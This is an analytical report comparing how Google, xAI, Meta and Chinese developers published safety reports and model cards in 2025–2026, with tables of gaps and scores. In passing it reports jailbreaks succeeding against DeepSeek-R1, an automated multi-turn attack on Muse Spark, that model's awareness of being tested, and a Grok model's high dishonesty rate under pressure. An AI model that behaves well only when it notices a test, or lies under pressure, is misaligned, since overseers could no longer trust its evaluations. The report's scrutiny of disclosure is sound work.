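A company that defends networks would have wanted that warning in March. Google had a reason for not requiring new dangerous-capability results before release. It tests models at regular intervals, and if one stays below an alert threshold, Google assumes that no model developed before the next round will reach the critical level. Its tests of Gemini 2.0 had therefore already given it confidence in Gemini 2.5. The newer model did stay below every critical level, though in cybersecurity the margin was smaller than for Gemini 2.0. Google included neither its reasoning nor the Gemini 2.0 results in the April card, so readers could not judge how much margin remained.

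The May card also gave new figures for the model that Google had released in March.

| Change from Gemini 1.5 Pro, in percentage points | Card of 16 April | Card of 9 May |
|---|---|---|
| Policy violations, text | −3.6 | −7.0 |
| Policy violations, several languages | −2.1 | −2.1 |
| Policy violations, images | −4.2 | −0.8 |
| Tone of refusals | +5.7 | +5.7 |
| Following instructions while staying safe | +12.6 | +4.3 |

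Google explained that it had improved its tests and that the new figures were not comparable with those in earlier cards. The revision gives developers some reason to wait before publishing, because early results can be provisional. Most of the improvement on images and about two thirds of the improvement in following instructions disappeared within 23 days. But Google updated the card and explained the change. Its benchmark scores were ready in March, and it could have published a card on launch day and revised it in the same way.

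### "Experimental" and "preview" models

Google explains its timing by the label it gave the model. According to *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin* (Gülen, 2025), Google publishes technical reports only for models it considers past the experimental stage. In the April card, Google promised one detailed technical report per model family, after the family became generally available. On that schedule, the late-June report was roughly on time. The British critics who wrote to Google that August counted from the day people could first use the model.

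The "experimental" label did not limit who could use the model, and someone planning a cyberattack gets the same help from an experimental model as from a finished one. A developer can still defend the distinction, because the label warns customers not to rely on the model and an early version may change within weeks. Google did replace the March version with one labelled 05-06 before the general release.

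The labels also changed between cards. In the April card, Google called the March model "Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview". In a footnote to the May card, it renamed the same model "Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental (03-25)" and kept "Preview" for the newer version. Google was probably matching the name to the model's technical identifier, which had contained "exp" all along. Even so, a reader in April would have thought the model had already left the experimental stage.

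Gemini 2.0 Pro never left the experimental stage. *Model cards*, Google DeepMind's list of its cards, has no entry for the model, only a footnote stating that Google released it "as an experimental model only". Google published some comparisons with Gemini 2.0 Pro in the May card for its successor. A developer that has to report only on finished models can avoid reporting indefinitely by replacing each experimental model with another.

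In an open letter published by the campaign group PauseAI in August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. They asked the company to define deployment as the moment a model becomes publicly accessible and to publish safety reports on a set timetable. They also wanted it to name the government agencies and other outside bodies that test each model, with the exact dates of testing (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’ over delayed Gemini*).

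The Seoul text sets no deadline for reports on individual models, so the critics had a stronger case about the report's content than about its lateness. Nolan and Kahn quote the 2023 White House commitments, which call for reports to include the safety evaluations a company conducts, including those for dangerous capabilities as far as it can responsibly disclose them. Google's April card had no such results, but the company published them a few weeks later, so secrecy probably doesn't explain the omission. Google had also agreed at Seoul to explain how outsiders, including governments, take part in assessing risks, but in April it would not tell Fortune whether any government had tested the model.

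Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments and that the UK AI Security Institute and other outside testers had examined Gemini 2.5. The reply came five months after the launch and answered one of the questions Fortune had asked in April. The statement Nolan quotes does not address the proposed definition of deployment.

### Grok 4

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, according to Microsoft's *Grok 4*, an entry in the catalogue of models that Microsoft offers its cloud customers. A day later Willison (2025), a software developer, noted on his blog that the model had no card. He was writing about a scandal over Grok, xAI's chatbot, which had been posting racist and antisemitic messages and calling itself "MechaHitler".

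xAI publishes the system prompts for its consumer products. In theory, an outsider could have looked there for the cause of the scandal. But on 12 July xAI blamed instructions that it had left out of the published prompts, including one telling Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct". Publishing the prompts had therefore been no substitute for publishing safety tests.

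Some of the sharpest criticism came from employees of rival companies. Boaz Barak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, complained that xAI had published no system card for Grok 4 and no information about dangerous-capability evaluations. Futurism's *Ring The Alarm* quotes him as saying that he had been reluctant to comment on a competitor. *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the release "reckless". Both men worked for competitors, and Barak's employer had released GPT-4.1 without a system card three months earlier, but anyone could confirm that xAI had not published one for Grok 4.

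xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) bears the words "Last updated: August 20, 2025". That gives a gap of 42 days, or less if xAI had posted an earlier version. In seven pages of text, xAI reported much more than Google had in its first card, including dangerous-capability results for biology, chemistry and cybersecurity.

xAI's greatest concern was biology. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about problems in laboratory work with viruses, the web version of Grok 4 answered 71% of the text questions correctly, while human experts scored 22.1%. On a test of finding mistakes in biological protocols, the web version scored 44% and the experts 38.4%. xAI cautioned that such scores measure knowledge that could help someone make a weapon and do not necessarily mean a higher risk. It had installed filters against requests about biological and chemical weapons but did not give the date it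 switched them on, so the public still cannot tell from the card whether they were in place on 9 July. For up to six weeks, the public also did not know that Grok 4 outscored specialists in virology.

The card's date is another weakness, because xAI tested the August versions of Grok 4, those "now available to our customers", with the safeguards it had added by then. Grok 4 answered almost none of the harmful requests in xAI's test set, even with a jailbreak added. xAI attributed much of this to a system prompt containing its refusal policy and a warning about jailbreaks, and wrote that the model refused far more harmful requests with the policy than without it. It gave no figures for the model without the prompt, so the card doesn't show how Grok 4 behaved at launch, when critics were complaining about it. Google avoided this problem in its May card by labelling each result with the version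 it had tested.

Microsoft's own test results were less favourable. The company found Grok 4 "less aligned" than the other models it had evaluated and offered through the same service, with a higher risk of harmful content and lower scores on jailbreak tests. The finding is undated and Microsoft's tests differed from xAI's, so the two results do not contradict each other. Customers who found Grok 4 through Microsoft's catalogue could read a warning there.

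xAI left the antisemitic posts out of the card. Its nearest test was for political bias. Staff asked the model pairs of mirrored questions, such as whether conservatives are more violent than liberals and the reverse, and a second model judged whether the answers differed in tone. Grok 4 scored 0.36 on a scale from 0 (no bias) to 1 (significant bias). The scandal involved a different kind of failure, in which the chatbot volunteered abuse.

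### How other developers compare

In 2025, other developers besides Google and xAI also published safety reports late. The table compares the gaps between release and report for Google and xAI with those for Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI releases that year.

| Release | Available from | First safety report | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI deep research | Early 2025 | System card | Several weeks |
| Google Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | Model card, 16 April | 22 days |
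| Meta Llama 4 | April 2025 | Model card, by 9 April | Days at most |
| OpenAI GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | None | No report |
| xAI Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | Model card, by 20 August | At most 42 days |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | Addendum to an existing system card | None |

Anthropic did best in this comparison, but its report was an addendum, which takes less work than a first report on a new model, and one release is limited evidence of a company's habits. OpenAI's delay with deep research most resembles Google's with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Meta published its Llama 4 card promptly, but critics found it as short on detail as Google's.

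Kevin Bankston, who advises the Center for Democracy and Technology on AI governance, told Nolan and Kahn that companies unable to keep even these voluntary promises were "clearly releasing models too quickly". The cases fit his explanation but don't prove it. Google had time to prepare a table of benchmark results, as did xAI six weeks later, so understaffing or a low priority for safety reporting would explain the delays about as well as haste.

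### Google and xAI after the summer of 2025

xAI published its next cards sooner. A week after the company issued a new safety framework in August 2025, it announced Grok Code Fast 1, a model for programming, and documented it in a card. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, an essay on the discussion site LessWrong, seized on one figure in it. On a test of whether a model lies under pressure, Grok Code Fast 1 was dishonest 71.9% of the time, although xAI's framework had set a limit of 50%. Grok 4 had scored 43% on the same test. xAI argued that the new model posed little risk because it was weaker than Grok 4 and meant for coding. The essay's criticism is fair, since xAI did not acknowledge that the model had exceeded its limit. But xAI had supplied the evidence itself, and early enough for critics to hold it to a promise it had only just made.

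xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), last updated on 19 September, states that the company tested the model before release. The *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), dated 17 November, makes a similar claim. The Grok 4 card does not say that xAI tested that model before launch.

xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), which the company updated at the end of December, declares compliance with a new Californian law on AI transparency. Legal duties may therefore account for some of the later documents, though xAI had already changed its habits by the autumn. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) is dated 7 April 2026 and covers malicious use, loss of control and several dangerous capabilities. For the next major model, xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* was on the company's own site by 17 July 2026. The subjects xAI listed in it include cybersecurity, biology, resistance to jailbreaks and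 mental health.

Google's list of model cards also shows that the company has published them more regularly. On 23 November 2026, the list had 16 entries dated that year for the Gemini family alone, many of them for small, fast models or models that handle audio or images.

| Model | Date on Google DeepMind's list |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February 2026 |
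| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 19 May 2026 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 21 July 2026 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 September 2026 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13 October 2026 |

These are the dates of each card's latest update, so a card existed by its date but may have first appeared earlier. Google's card for Gemini 3.5 Flash existed by 19 May 2026, before the claim that July that Gemini 3.5 had no safety report. The claim could still be true if it referred to a longer report on dangerous capabilities, because the list shows only that a card exists.

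The Gemini 3.8 Flash card is dated 2 September, the launch date reported in iClarified's *Google Launches Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber*, so Google had a card up on the first day. The timing is less clear for Gemini 4 Argon, which Google announced with restricted access on 30 September, according to 9to5Google's *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model*. Its card could have been published that day and updated on 13 October, or first published 13 days after the announcement. A delay would matter less than with Gemini 2.5 Pro, because few people had access to Argon at first.

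The list would mislead anyone who used it to measure older gaps. It gives 27 June 2025 as the date for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro* (2025) shows that Google revised the card that day for general availability and referred readers to the technical report. Counting from the launch to that date would give 94 days, four times the true gap. Google could prevent such mistakes by listing the first publication date beside the latest one and keeping the old versions available.

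### Chinese developers

In October 2026 SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, reported on safety disclosure by nine Chinese developers: Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, StepFun, Tencent and Z.ai. It had reviewed 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. Only 31 of them (3.6%) had a published safety result that the researchers could match to the model, and for nine (1.1%) that result was available at or before launch. The researchers found no safety disclosure for 813, according to The Indian Express. The remaining 13 may have had safety statements too general to count as results.

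Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026), a news report in Arabic, gives the fullest account of the method. The researchers recorded each release's date and licence and whether its weights were open. They then searched model cards, launch notes and technical reports for a number or a substantive conclusion about safety. They counted results on harmful output, jailbreaks, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities, but not general statements that the company had trained or tested the model for safety. DeepSeek, for example, describes safety evaluations and simulated attacks in a public document on its training methods, but readers cannot tie that description to a result for any one model.

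The researchers also did not apply a main model's result to its other sizes and versions. This rule makes sense for a reader interested in one particular model, since the case of GPT-4.1 showed that smaller or less capable models can need their own tests. It also lowers the percentage considerably. If a company releases a model in eight sizes and publishes a thorough report on only the largest, its disclosure rate is 12.5%, while a rival that releases one model with a single jailbreak score has a rate of 100%. SemiAnalysis warned against ranking the companies by their percentages, because they name and count their versions differently.

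The share of documented releases depends partly on what is counted. Leaving out the 116 research models would raise it only to 4.2%, even if all 31 documented releases were among the remaining 741 product models. Grouping models into families would have a larger effect. If every ten releases formed one family and each documented release belonged to a different family, which are generous assumptions for the companies, about 36% of families would have had a published safety result and about 10% would have had one by launch. The starting year also lowers the share, because the count begins two years before OpenAI published the GPT-4 card.

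SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American developers, so its 3.6% figure doesn't measure how far Chinese companies lag behind them. Under the same rule, the American figure would probably be lower than many people expect. GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano would count as three releases with no results at launch. The scores OpenAI published for GPT-4.1 a month later would count for only one of them. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 would count as documented, but only after launch.

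Two of the findings depend less on the counting rule. For 22 of the 31 releases with a safety result, the Chinese developers published it only after launch. SemiAnalysis also found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with public dangerous-capability tests covering cyberattacks, biology and loss of control. Adding or removing minor releases would not change that. In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report* had already found major gaps in risk disclosure at DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai, but also at Meta and xAI.

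All these figures concern what the companies publish. In the Reuters story on the study, *Selon un rapport, les développeurs chinois d'IA ne publient les résultats*, Baptista stresses that the companies may have run tests and kept the results private.

DeepSeek has published more about safety than its general statements suggest. According to *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?*, an article in Lingua Sinica, a newsletter about China, the company's technical papers report that jailbreaks succeeded against its model up to three times as often as against comparable models from Alibaba, Anthropic and OpenAI. Companies rarely publish such unflattering results about themselves. DeepSeek claimed that an additional risk control system solved the problem. But when Lingua Sinica's team tried DeepSeek-R1 on the company's website, where that system was presumably running, it took them only minutes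 to obtain instructions for making poisons and explosives.

Few customers would come across such a result. The *DeepSeek Transparency Report* from Stanford CRFM, a research centre that tracks what AI companies disclose, had to rely on a supplement to an article in the journal *Nature* for details of DeepSeek's training data. A developer can disclose information where buyers are unlikely to look, and long after they have started using the model.

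DeepSeek was also inconsistent from one release to the next. *The problem with DeepSeek*, published by the AI policy newsletter Transformer, reported that the documentation for V3.2, released with open weights in December 2025, did not mention any pre-release safety tests. Transformer thought the model was probably too weak to be dangerous, but objected to the practice because users can easily remove an open model's safeguards and the developer cannot take the model back if a later test goes badly. A company such as Google can tighten its filters or withdraw access when a late test reveals a problem, whereas test results for a model like V3.2 can affect whether people get it only if they are available before release.

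Chinese regulation gives developers little reason to publish earlier. According to SemiAnalysis, the country's binding rules mainly govern AI applications and their effects on users, and do not require developers to publish risk assessments based on what a model can do. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of conversations around an AI conference in Shanghai, found that leading Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as a matter of complying with rules rather than as a research priority.

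## What the safety report contains: Meta from Llama 4 to Muse Spark

Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, on 5 April 2025 and published a model card for them within days. The card included no safety test results. Meta's report on its next major model, Muse Spark, published a year later, is more than 150 pages long and includes dozens of safety scores.

### The safety part of the Llama 4 card

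Meta's *Llama-4-Scout-17B-16E*, the card for both models, is exact about performance and resources. Its benchmark tables state the scoring rule for each test, and Meta put the greenhouse gas emissions from training at 1,999 tons. The safety section contains no scores, only a long prose description of what Meta did.

The first passages cover training, for which Meta combined examples from its vendors' staff with synthetic ones and used classifiers to pick good prompts and answers. Meta worked hard to stop the model refusing harmless requests and to remove "preachy" language from its replies. It gave no refusal rate for harmless or harmful requests. Training a model to refuse less can also make it answer more of the requests it should turn down, and readers cannot tell whether that happened here without both rates.

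Meta then described its tests for common uses, such as chatbots and questions about images. It built sets of adversarial prompts and ran them on Llama models combined with Llama Guard 3, a separate program that filters users' requests and the model's answers. The card omits the size of these sets and the failure rates. Even the failure rates would only show how the model performs with the filter, and anyone who downloads Llama 4 can run it without one. Meta listed the kinds of experts on its red team, including specialists in cybersecurity and multilingual content, but not how many people took part or what they found.

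The passages that matter most come under the heading "Critical Risks". The table shows what Meta disclosed about each of the three.

| Risk | Named test | Sample | Score | Threshold | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive materials | None | None | None | None | None |
| Child safety | None | None | None | None | None |
| Cyber attack | None | None | None | None | No plausible catastrophic risk |

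The first heading lists five kinds of material, but the assessment Meta described covers only chemical and biological weapons. Meta used "expert-designed" evaluations to test whether Llama 4 could meaningfully help malicious actors plan or carry out attacks with these weapons, but did not report the result.

On child safety, a team of experts assessed what the model could produce. Meta used their findings for further fine-tuning and red teaming, and extended its tests to several languages and to prompts with more than one image. The documentation does not include child safety results for the finished model.

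The cyber passage is the most detailed. Meta first identified which capabilities an attacker would need from a model, then built challenges to test for them in Llama 4 and comparable models. The challenges covered automating attacks, finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and automating other harmful work. Meta concluded that the models "do not introduce risk plausibly enabling catastrophic cyber outcomes". This is a meaningful finding, but it does not rule out lesser harm, such as better phishing emails.

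Some developers will not have seen even this conclusion, which is the last sentence of the card's cyber passage. It is missing from two catalogue pages through which businesses find the model, NVIDIA's *llama-4-scout-17b-16e-instruct* and Microsoft's *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct*. Both reproduce the rest of the passage almost word for word. NVIDIA and Microsoft may have copied the card before Meta added the sentence.

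Meta had published more about the previous generation, Llama 3, including its researchers' results on eight kinds of cyber risk. For Llama 4, the European Open Source AI Index, which rates how open AI models are, found no technical paper, only a web page with a general introduction.

### What Meta had said it would assess

Meta had a safety framework in force when it released Llama 4. AGORA's *Meta Frontier AI Framework (Version 1.1)* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, dates the framework to 3 February 2025. Under it, Meta would model threats, assess risks and run evaluations before deciding who could access a model and whether to develop it further. The framework concentrated on catastrophic outcomes from cyberattacks and from chemical and biological weapons. This focus probably explains why the Llama 4 card has so little on radiological, nuclear and explosive materials,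 although they appear in its heading.

The framework included a "critical risk" category for systems too dangerous to develop, which Tom's Guide covered in *Meta acknowledges 'critical risk' AI systems that are too dangerous to develop*. Under the framework, staff would estimate the residual risk (the risk remaining after safeguards) from the evaluations and the measures already in place. Research or product teams would review the estimate, and a leadership team would then approve the release, ask for more testing or require further safeguards.

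The card leaves out most of the steps in this procedure. It describes the threats Meta considered and gives a conclusion about cyberattacks, but it does not state the residual risk for chemical and biological weapons or which risk category Llama 4 fell into.

If Meta followed its own procedure, a leadership team saw the evaluations and judged the remaining risk acceptable. That is a reasonable guess, but it depends entirely on trusting the company. Meta states in the card that it ran the tests, so the missing results do not show that it skipped them, nor do they show that Llama 4 did badly. Meta published a conclusion on cyberattacks and none on biology, but this gap may not be meaningful, since careless drafting would also produce it.

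Security is a weak explanation for the lack of results in the Llama 4 card. A developer has good reason to keep the questions in a biological weapons test private but much less reason to withhold the scores, and Meta published such scores for Muse Spark in 2026. Meta had also made the White House commitments of 2023, which asked for more on safety evaluations than the Llama 4 card provides.

### Passing the work to developers

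Meta wrote the card for people who would build their own products on Llama 4, and left much of the safety work to them. The card puts developers "in the driver seat to tailor safety for their use case". Meta told them to run their own safety tests before deploying any application, and to take responsibility for languages beyond the twelve Llama 4 supported. The licence supplies the model "as is" and makes the user solely responsible for deciding whether it is suitable.

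A sensible reason to divide the work this way is that a crime novelist's writing assistant and a homework helper for children need different limits, and Meta cannot know which a customer is building. A single strict setting would make the model useless for some honest purposes and still be too loose for others. Meta acknowledged that its testing had not covered every scenario and could not, which is true of any general-purpose model.

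Meta also supplied Prompt Guard, which looks for attempts to manipulate the model, and Code Shield, which looks for insecure code in its output. The fourth version of Meta's filter, Llama Guard, was built to handle the mix of text and images that Llama 4 accepts. According to documentation quoted in Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report*, Llama Guard 4 sorts material into 14 hazard categories, including indiscriminate weapons and child sexual exploitation. Developers have to choose whether to filter requests or answers, Meta explains in a copy of the filter's card hosted by NVIDIA. Filtering requests stops unsafe material before the model responds. Filtering answers gives the model a chance to handle a bad request safely, so the filter acts only if the model fails. In some of Meta's internal tests, filtering requests cut violations more than filtering answers did, but it also raised the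 overall refusal rate more.

This is practical advice, and more than many developers of open models provide. The tools help protect an honest business from customers who misuse its product, but they don't stop someone who downloads Llama 4 to misuse it, because that person will leave the filters out.

Most businesses also cannot take over the tests for catastrophic risks. A company building a customer service chatbot can check whether it insults people, but it cannot assemble virologists to find out whether the underlying model would help someone grow a pathogen, and it should not handle the material such a test requires. Meta's tests of this kind on Muse Spark used an isolated computing cluster and consultants with decades of experience in biodefence. It makes sense to leave tone and refusals to the developer who knows the product, but only Meta could test properly for weapons risks, and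 it did not share the results.

### Why open weights make thin documentation worse

Meta cannot recall downloaded copies of Llama 4 or see how people use them. Most of the evidence it can ever offer about the model's dangers will therefore come from tests done before release.

Open weights also change which tests are relevant. Attackers can remove an open model's safeguards, so a good refusal score does not show how the model behaves afterwards. Readers need to know what the model can do without its safety training, and how much more it can do after further training on, for example, laboratory protocols. The Llama 4 card does not mention such a test, although Meta may have run one.

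Supporters of open models rightly reply that anyone can test them. Researchers don't need permission, a special account or an agreement about what they may publish. Stanford's researchers gave Meta credit for this when they asked how outsiders could get access for research. A thin safety report may be the only source on a closed model, whereas outsiders can in principle produce the missing results for Llama 4 themselves. But they can do so only after the release, when the results can no longer affect it, and they cannot find out what Meta knew when it decided to release the model.

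Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, made a broader argument in an essay of August 2026. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* quotes him calling for "balance of power as the foundation of safety". On this view, spreading strong models widely protects people because no single company or government can then dominate the rest. This is a serious position on whether to release weights, but it gives no reason to release them with less information. If everyone's safety depends on many people being able to defend themselves, those people would presumably want to know what the models can do.

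### The LMArena score

Meta advertised Llama 4 Maverick with a score of 1417 on LMArena, a website where visitors compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. An experimental version earned that score, and it differed from the model people could download. Even if the score was accurate, it could mislead developers who assumed it described the released model. This incident did not involve safety, but the same mistake in a safety report would be harder to catch because outsiders have no public leaderboard on which to notice the discrepancy.

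A more serious accusation followed, that Meta had trained its models on the questions in public tests. Fortune (2026) quotes a Meta executive, who has since left, as saying "that's simply not true and we would never do that". Nothing in the public record contradicts him. Meta could have made the denial easier to believe by publishing a measurement of how much its training data overlapped with the tests, but Stanford's researchers looked for one and did not find it.

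### Which questions Meta answered

Stanford CRFM scored Llama 4's documentation question by question, giving one point for each adequate answer. Its researchers used the model card, Meta's website and framework, and the Llama Guard documentation. The table covers the main questions about risks and safeguards.

| Question | Point | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Which risks did Meta consider? | Yes | The card lists them |
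| When would a risk be too high? | Yes | The framework sets thresholds |
| What did the risk evaluations find? | No | Meta describes assessments without results |
| Could outsiders repeat the evaluations? | No | No code or prompts |
| Who outside Meta tested the model before release? | No | No information |
| Whom did Meta contract to evaluate risks? | No | No information |
| Which safeguards did Meta add in the later stages of training? | No | The description is too vague |
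| Which risk does each safeguard address? | No | Only Llama Guard's categories, which did not count |
| How much did the safeguards reduce the risks? | No | No information |

On risk, Meta earned points for plans and lists but none for results. It did earn a point for publishing capability results, so a company could meet the researchers' standard for reporting results. To show what would have satisfied them on risk, they wrote a sample answer, a few lines long, that named one public test and gave the success rate of attacks for each of five risks.

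Some of the scoring is open to dispute. The researchers did not count Llama Guard as a safeguard because they asked about changes to the model during training, and Llama Guard is a separate program that runs after release. This is a strict reading for a company that deliberately puts part of its protection outside the model. They also withheld a point because Meta did not explain how it prevents theft of the weights, though this question makes little sense for a model that anyone can download. Neither objection changes the fact that evaluation results are missing. The points also measure openness rather than safety, so a company could have earned the point on outside testing by stating that nobody outside had tested the model.

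### Muse Spark

Meta announced Muse Spark, the first model from its new division Meta Superintelligence Labs, on 8 April 2026. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) called it "a clean break" from Llama. The model was proprietary, so people could use it in Meta's assistant, Meta AI, but could not download the weights. At launch, Meta described its safety testing in a blog post, according to Fortune (2026). The full report is dated 28 April, 20 days later, a delay close to Google's with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

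By then, Meta had replaced its framework with the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, which adds loss of control to the two earlier areas of risk. When Meta announced its new reports, it promised that they would give the reasons for its decisions and explain "where our evaluations fell short".

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* has nearly everything that was missing from the Llama 4 card. It names the tests, usually gives the number of questions, and states which version of the model was used for each result. Meta tested the plain model, the complete Meta AI product with its filters and system prompt, and a version without safety training, which was meant to show the most the model could do. The report also lists the chief AI officer and the director of alignment and risk as responsible for the risk decisions.

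Before safeguards, Meta rated Muse Spark "high risk" for chemical and biological weapons because it could not rule out that the model would substantially help someone carry out one of the attacks described in Meta's framework. With safeguards, it rated the remaining risk "moderate or lower". It also rated the risks from cyberattacks and loss of control "moderate or lower".

The report's evidence on weapons includes general biology and chemistry tests, which show whether a model has knowledge that could be used for good or harm. Meta also worked with Faculty, an AI company, on 44 tasks closer to actual attacks. These cover steps that would normally hold an attacker back, such as making, purifying or releasing a harmful agent. Meta rated Muse Spark's answers as at least possibly enabling on 10 of the 15 chemical tasks, half of the 16 biological tasks, and 92% of the 13 tasks about planning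 and carrying out an attack.

"Possibly enabling" meant that the answers earned at least half the points on a marking scheme written by experts. One of the open-weight models in the comparison did the marking, so it also graded its own answers. Meta's experts disagreed about which mistakes would make an attack fail, so Meta left that part of the marking out. On the other hand, the model being tested had no internet access or other tools, so Meta treats the figures as a lower bound. Meta includes all of these qualifications in the report, whereas the Llama 4 card had no such figures.

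The strongest open-weight model in the comparison, which Meta does not name, did about as well as Muse Spark. It completed 8 of the chemical tasks and 9 of the biological ones. People who want to misuse a model could already download one of similar ability, so Meta's safeguards on its own product reduce the total danger by less than the ratings suggest.

Meta reports that the finished product refused 98% of the requests in one biological test set and 99.4% in a chemical one. Meta also monitors users for persistent attempts and long-term patterns, but it withholds the details to avoid weakening the system. The move from "high" to "moderate or lower" rests partly on published refusal rates and partly on monitoring that readers cannot verify. The report also shows the limits of refusals in general. An automated attacker that adapted its approach over several turns got the plain model to break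 Meta's content rules 44.6% of the time.

Meta published other poor results. In staged scenarios where the model acted as an agent, it took harmful actions 47.7% of the time, though Meta notes that Meta AI does not yet let it act that way. Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, found that Muse Spark recognised when it was being tested more often than any other model the group had examined. A model that behaves well only when it notices a test can pass every evaluation in the report. Meta followed up and found that this awareness had some effect on behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of which had informed the launch.

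Publishing figures also lets readers catch mistakes. Meta wrote that Muse Spark matched or beat comparable models on all but one of five computational biology tasks, but its own chart shows another exception that Meta does not mention. On identifying a virus's binding protein, Muse Spark scored 60, while the three models from other companies scored 80, 90 and 100. With few trials, the difference might be due to chance, but Meta's claim is at best generous.

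Several outside groups had a part in the work, in quite different roles.

| Outside group | Role |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Tested the model independently for alignment and awareness of tests |
| SecureBio | Supplied biology tests and advised on biosecurity |
| Faculty | Built the tests of attack tasks with Meta |
| Deloitte and Frontier Design | Advised on biological and chemical risks |
| University of Maryland and Scale AI | Built PropensityBench, which Meta ran before release |

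The last entry comes from the University of Maryland's *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta's New AI Model*. Most of these groups helped Meta design its tests or supplied material for them, which improves the evidence but does not make it independent.

Meta chose not to publish its test results for ordinary harmful content, which leaves one large gap in the report. It tested the product across many categories and languages, but says only that the product met internal standards, which Meta set partly by looking at competitors. These tests presumably covered child safety, one of the three critical risks in the Llama 4 card, so readers were no better informed about that risk a year later.

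### What the 2026 tests reveal about Llama 4

Meta included Llama 4 Maverick in several of the biology and chemistry comparisons, and so published some of the results missing from the 2025 card.

| Test | Llama 4 Maverick | Muse Spark |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 26.1% | 49.7% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 41.2% | 54.4% |
| Human Pathogens Capabilities Test | 44.9% | 55.7% |
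| WMDP-Bio (knowledge related to biological weapons) | 85.9% | 88.4% |
| WMDP-Chem (the same for chemical weapons) | 77.1% | 85.6% |
| ProtocolQA (finding errors in lab protocols) | 64.7% | 87.3% |

Llama 4 Maverick, which anyone could download, seems to have scored slightly higher than human experts on the virology test. xAI reported in its Grok 4 card that human specialists scored 22.1%, though the two companies may not have run the test in exactly the same form. On WMDP-Bio, Meta cites an expert score of about 60% on a subset of the questions, well below Llama 4's.

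Other results are more reassuring. Llama 4 scored zero on three of the five computational biology tasks, which require a model to use software tools and not just answer questions. It had plenty of textbook knowledge but little ability to carry out the work. A competent assessor could have looked at both sets of scores in April 2025 and approved the release. The scores date from the Muse Spark evaluation, so they don't show what Meta measured before releasing Llama 4. Still, a short table of such scores would have given developers and governments information they had reason to want.

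### Muse Glimmer and the return to open weights

Meta continued to publish long reports for its hosted models. The *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* covers a mode in which several copies of the model work on a problem together, and finds the same levels of risk. The *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report*, for the July 2026 update, is more than 100 pages long and includes interviews with the model about its training.

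On 10 August 2026, Meta released Muse Glimmer, an open-weights model with 30 billion parameters. Its documentation looks more like Llama 4's than Muse Spark's. In a copy of the card posted on Hugging Face, Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B*, the safety material is a brief list covering refusals, privacy, the risks of letting the model act as an agent, and the framework's three areas of catastrophic risk. Meta rates chemical and biological risk as moderate or lower, which is an improvement on Llama 4, for which it gave no conclusion in this area. However, the card does not include the kind of evidence that Meta supplied for Muse Spark.

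Meta's full report on Muse Spark, Glimmer's stronger relative, does not cover malicious fine-tuning, the form of misuse that Glimmer's open release makes possible. Meta left it out because it assumed "a user without access to model weights", but everyone who downloads Glimmer has that access. On this point, Meta cannot use OpenAI's reasoning about GPT-4.1 and rely on the stronger model's report to defend Glimmer's shorter treatment.

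The same problem will be larger for the next model. According to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026), Meta promised in August to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, a more powerful model than Glimmer, within a few weeks. The original Muse Spark was high risk for chemical and biological weapons until Meta added safeguards. These included monitoring users for suspicious patterns, which Meta cannot do when the model runs on other people's computers. If version 1.2 is at least as capable in biology, Meta will need to test what the model can do after hostile fine-tuning and find another way to reduce the risk before releasing the weights.

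## The 2026 safety reports compared line by line

By the autumn of 2026, the amount of reading had become a problem for anyone comparing safety reports. *Model cards...collect ‘em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026) gathered about 476,000 words from 22 model and system cards and their accompanying documents. The system cards averaged 30,700 words, or roughly two hours of reading each. Its goal was to fit the useful parts of a release onto something the size of a trading card. It found that companies often test different things, and that two companies reporting the same benchmark may have used different tasks from it, different tools or different amounts of reasoning.

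It helps to decide what to compare before reading the reports, because a reader who starts from the numbers will end up comparing whatever each company chose to put in its charts.

### Eight questions for any test result

The questions below are adapted from STREAM, a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests. McCaslin and colleagues proposed it in 2025 after consulting 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society. Under STREAM, a developer should explain how a test relates to a threat, how staff built and graded it, how they drew out the model's abilities, how well people do on the same task, and how the results led to the conclusion. Most of the questions also apply to cyber tests.

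| Question | What to look for |
|---|---|
| Threat | Who might do what harm with the model's help |
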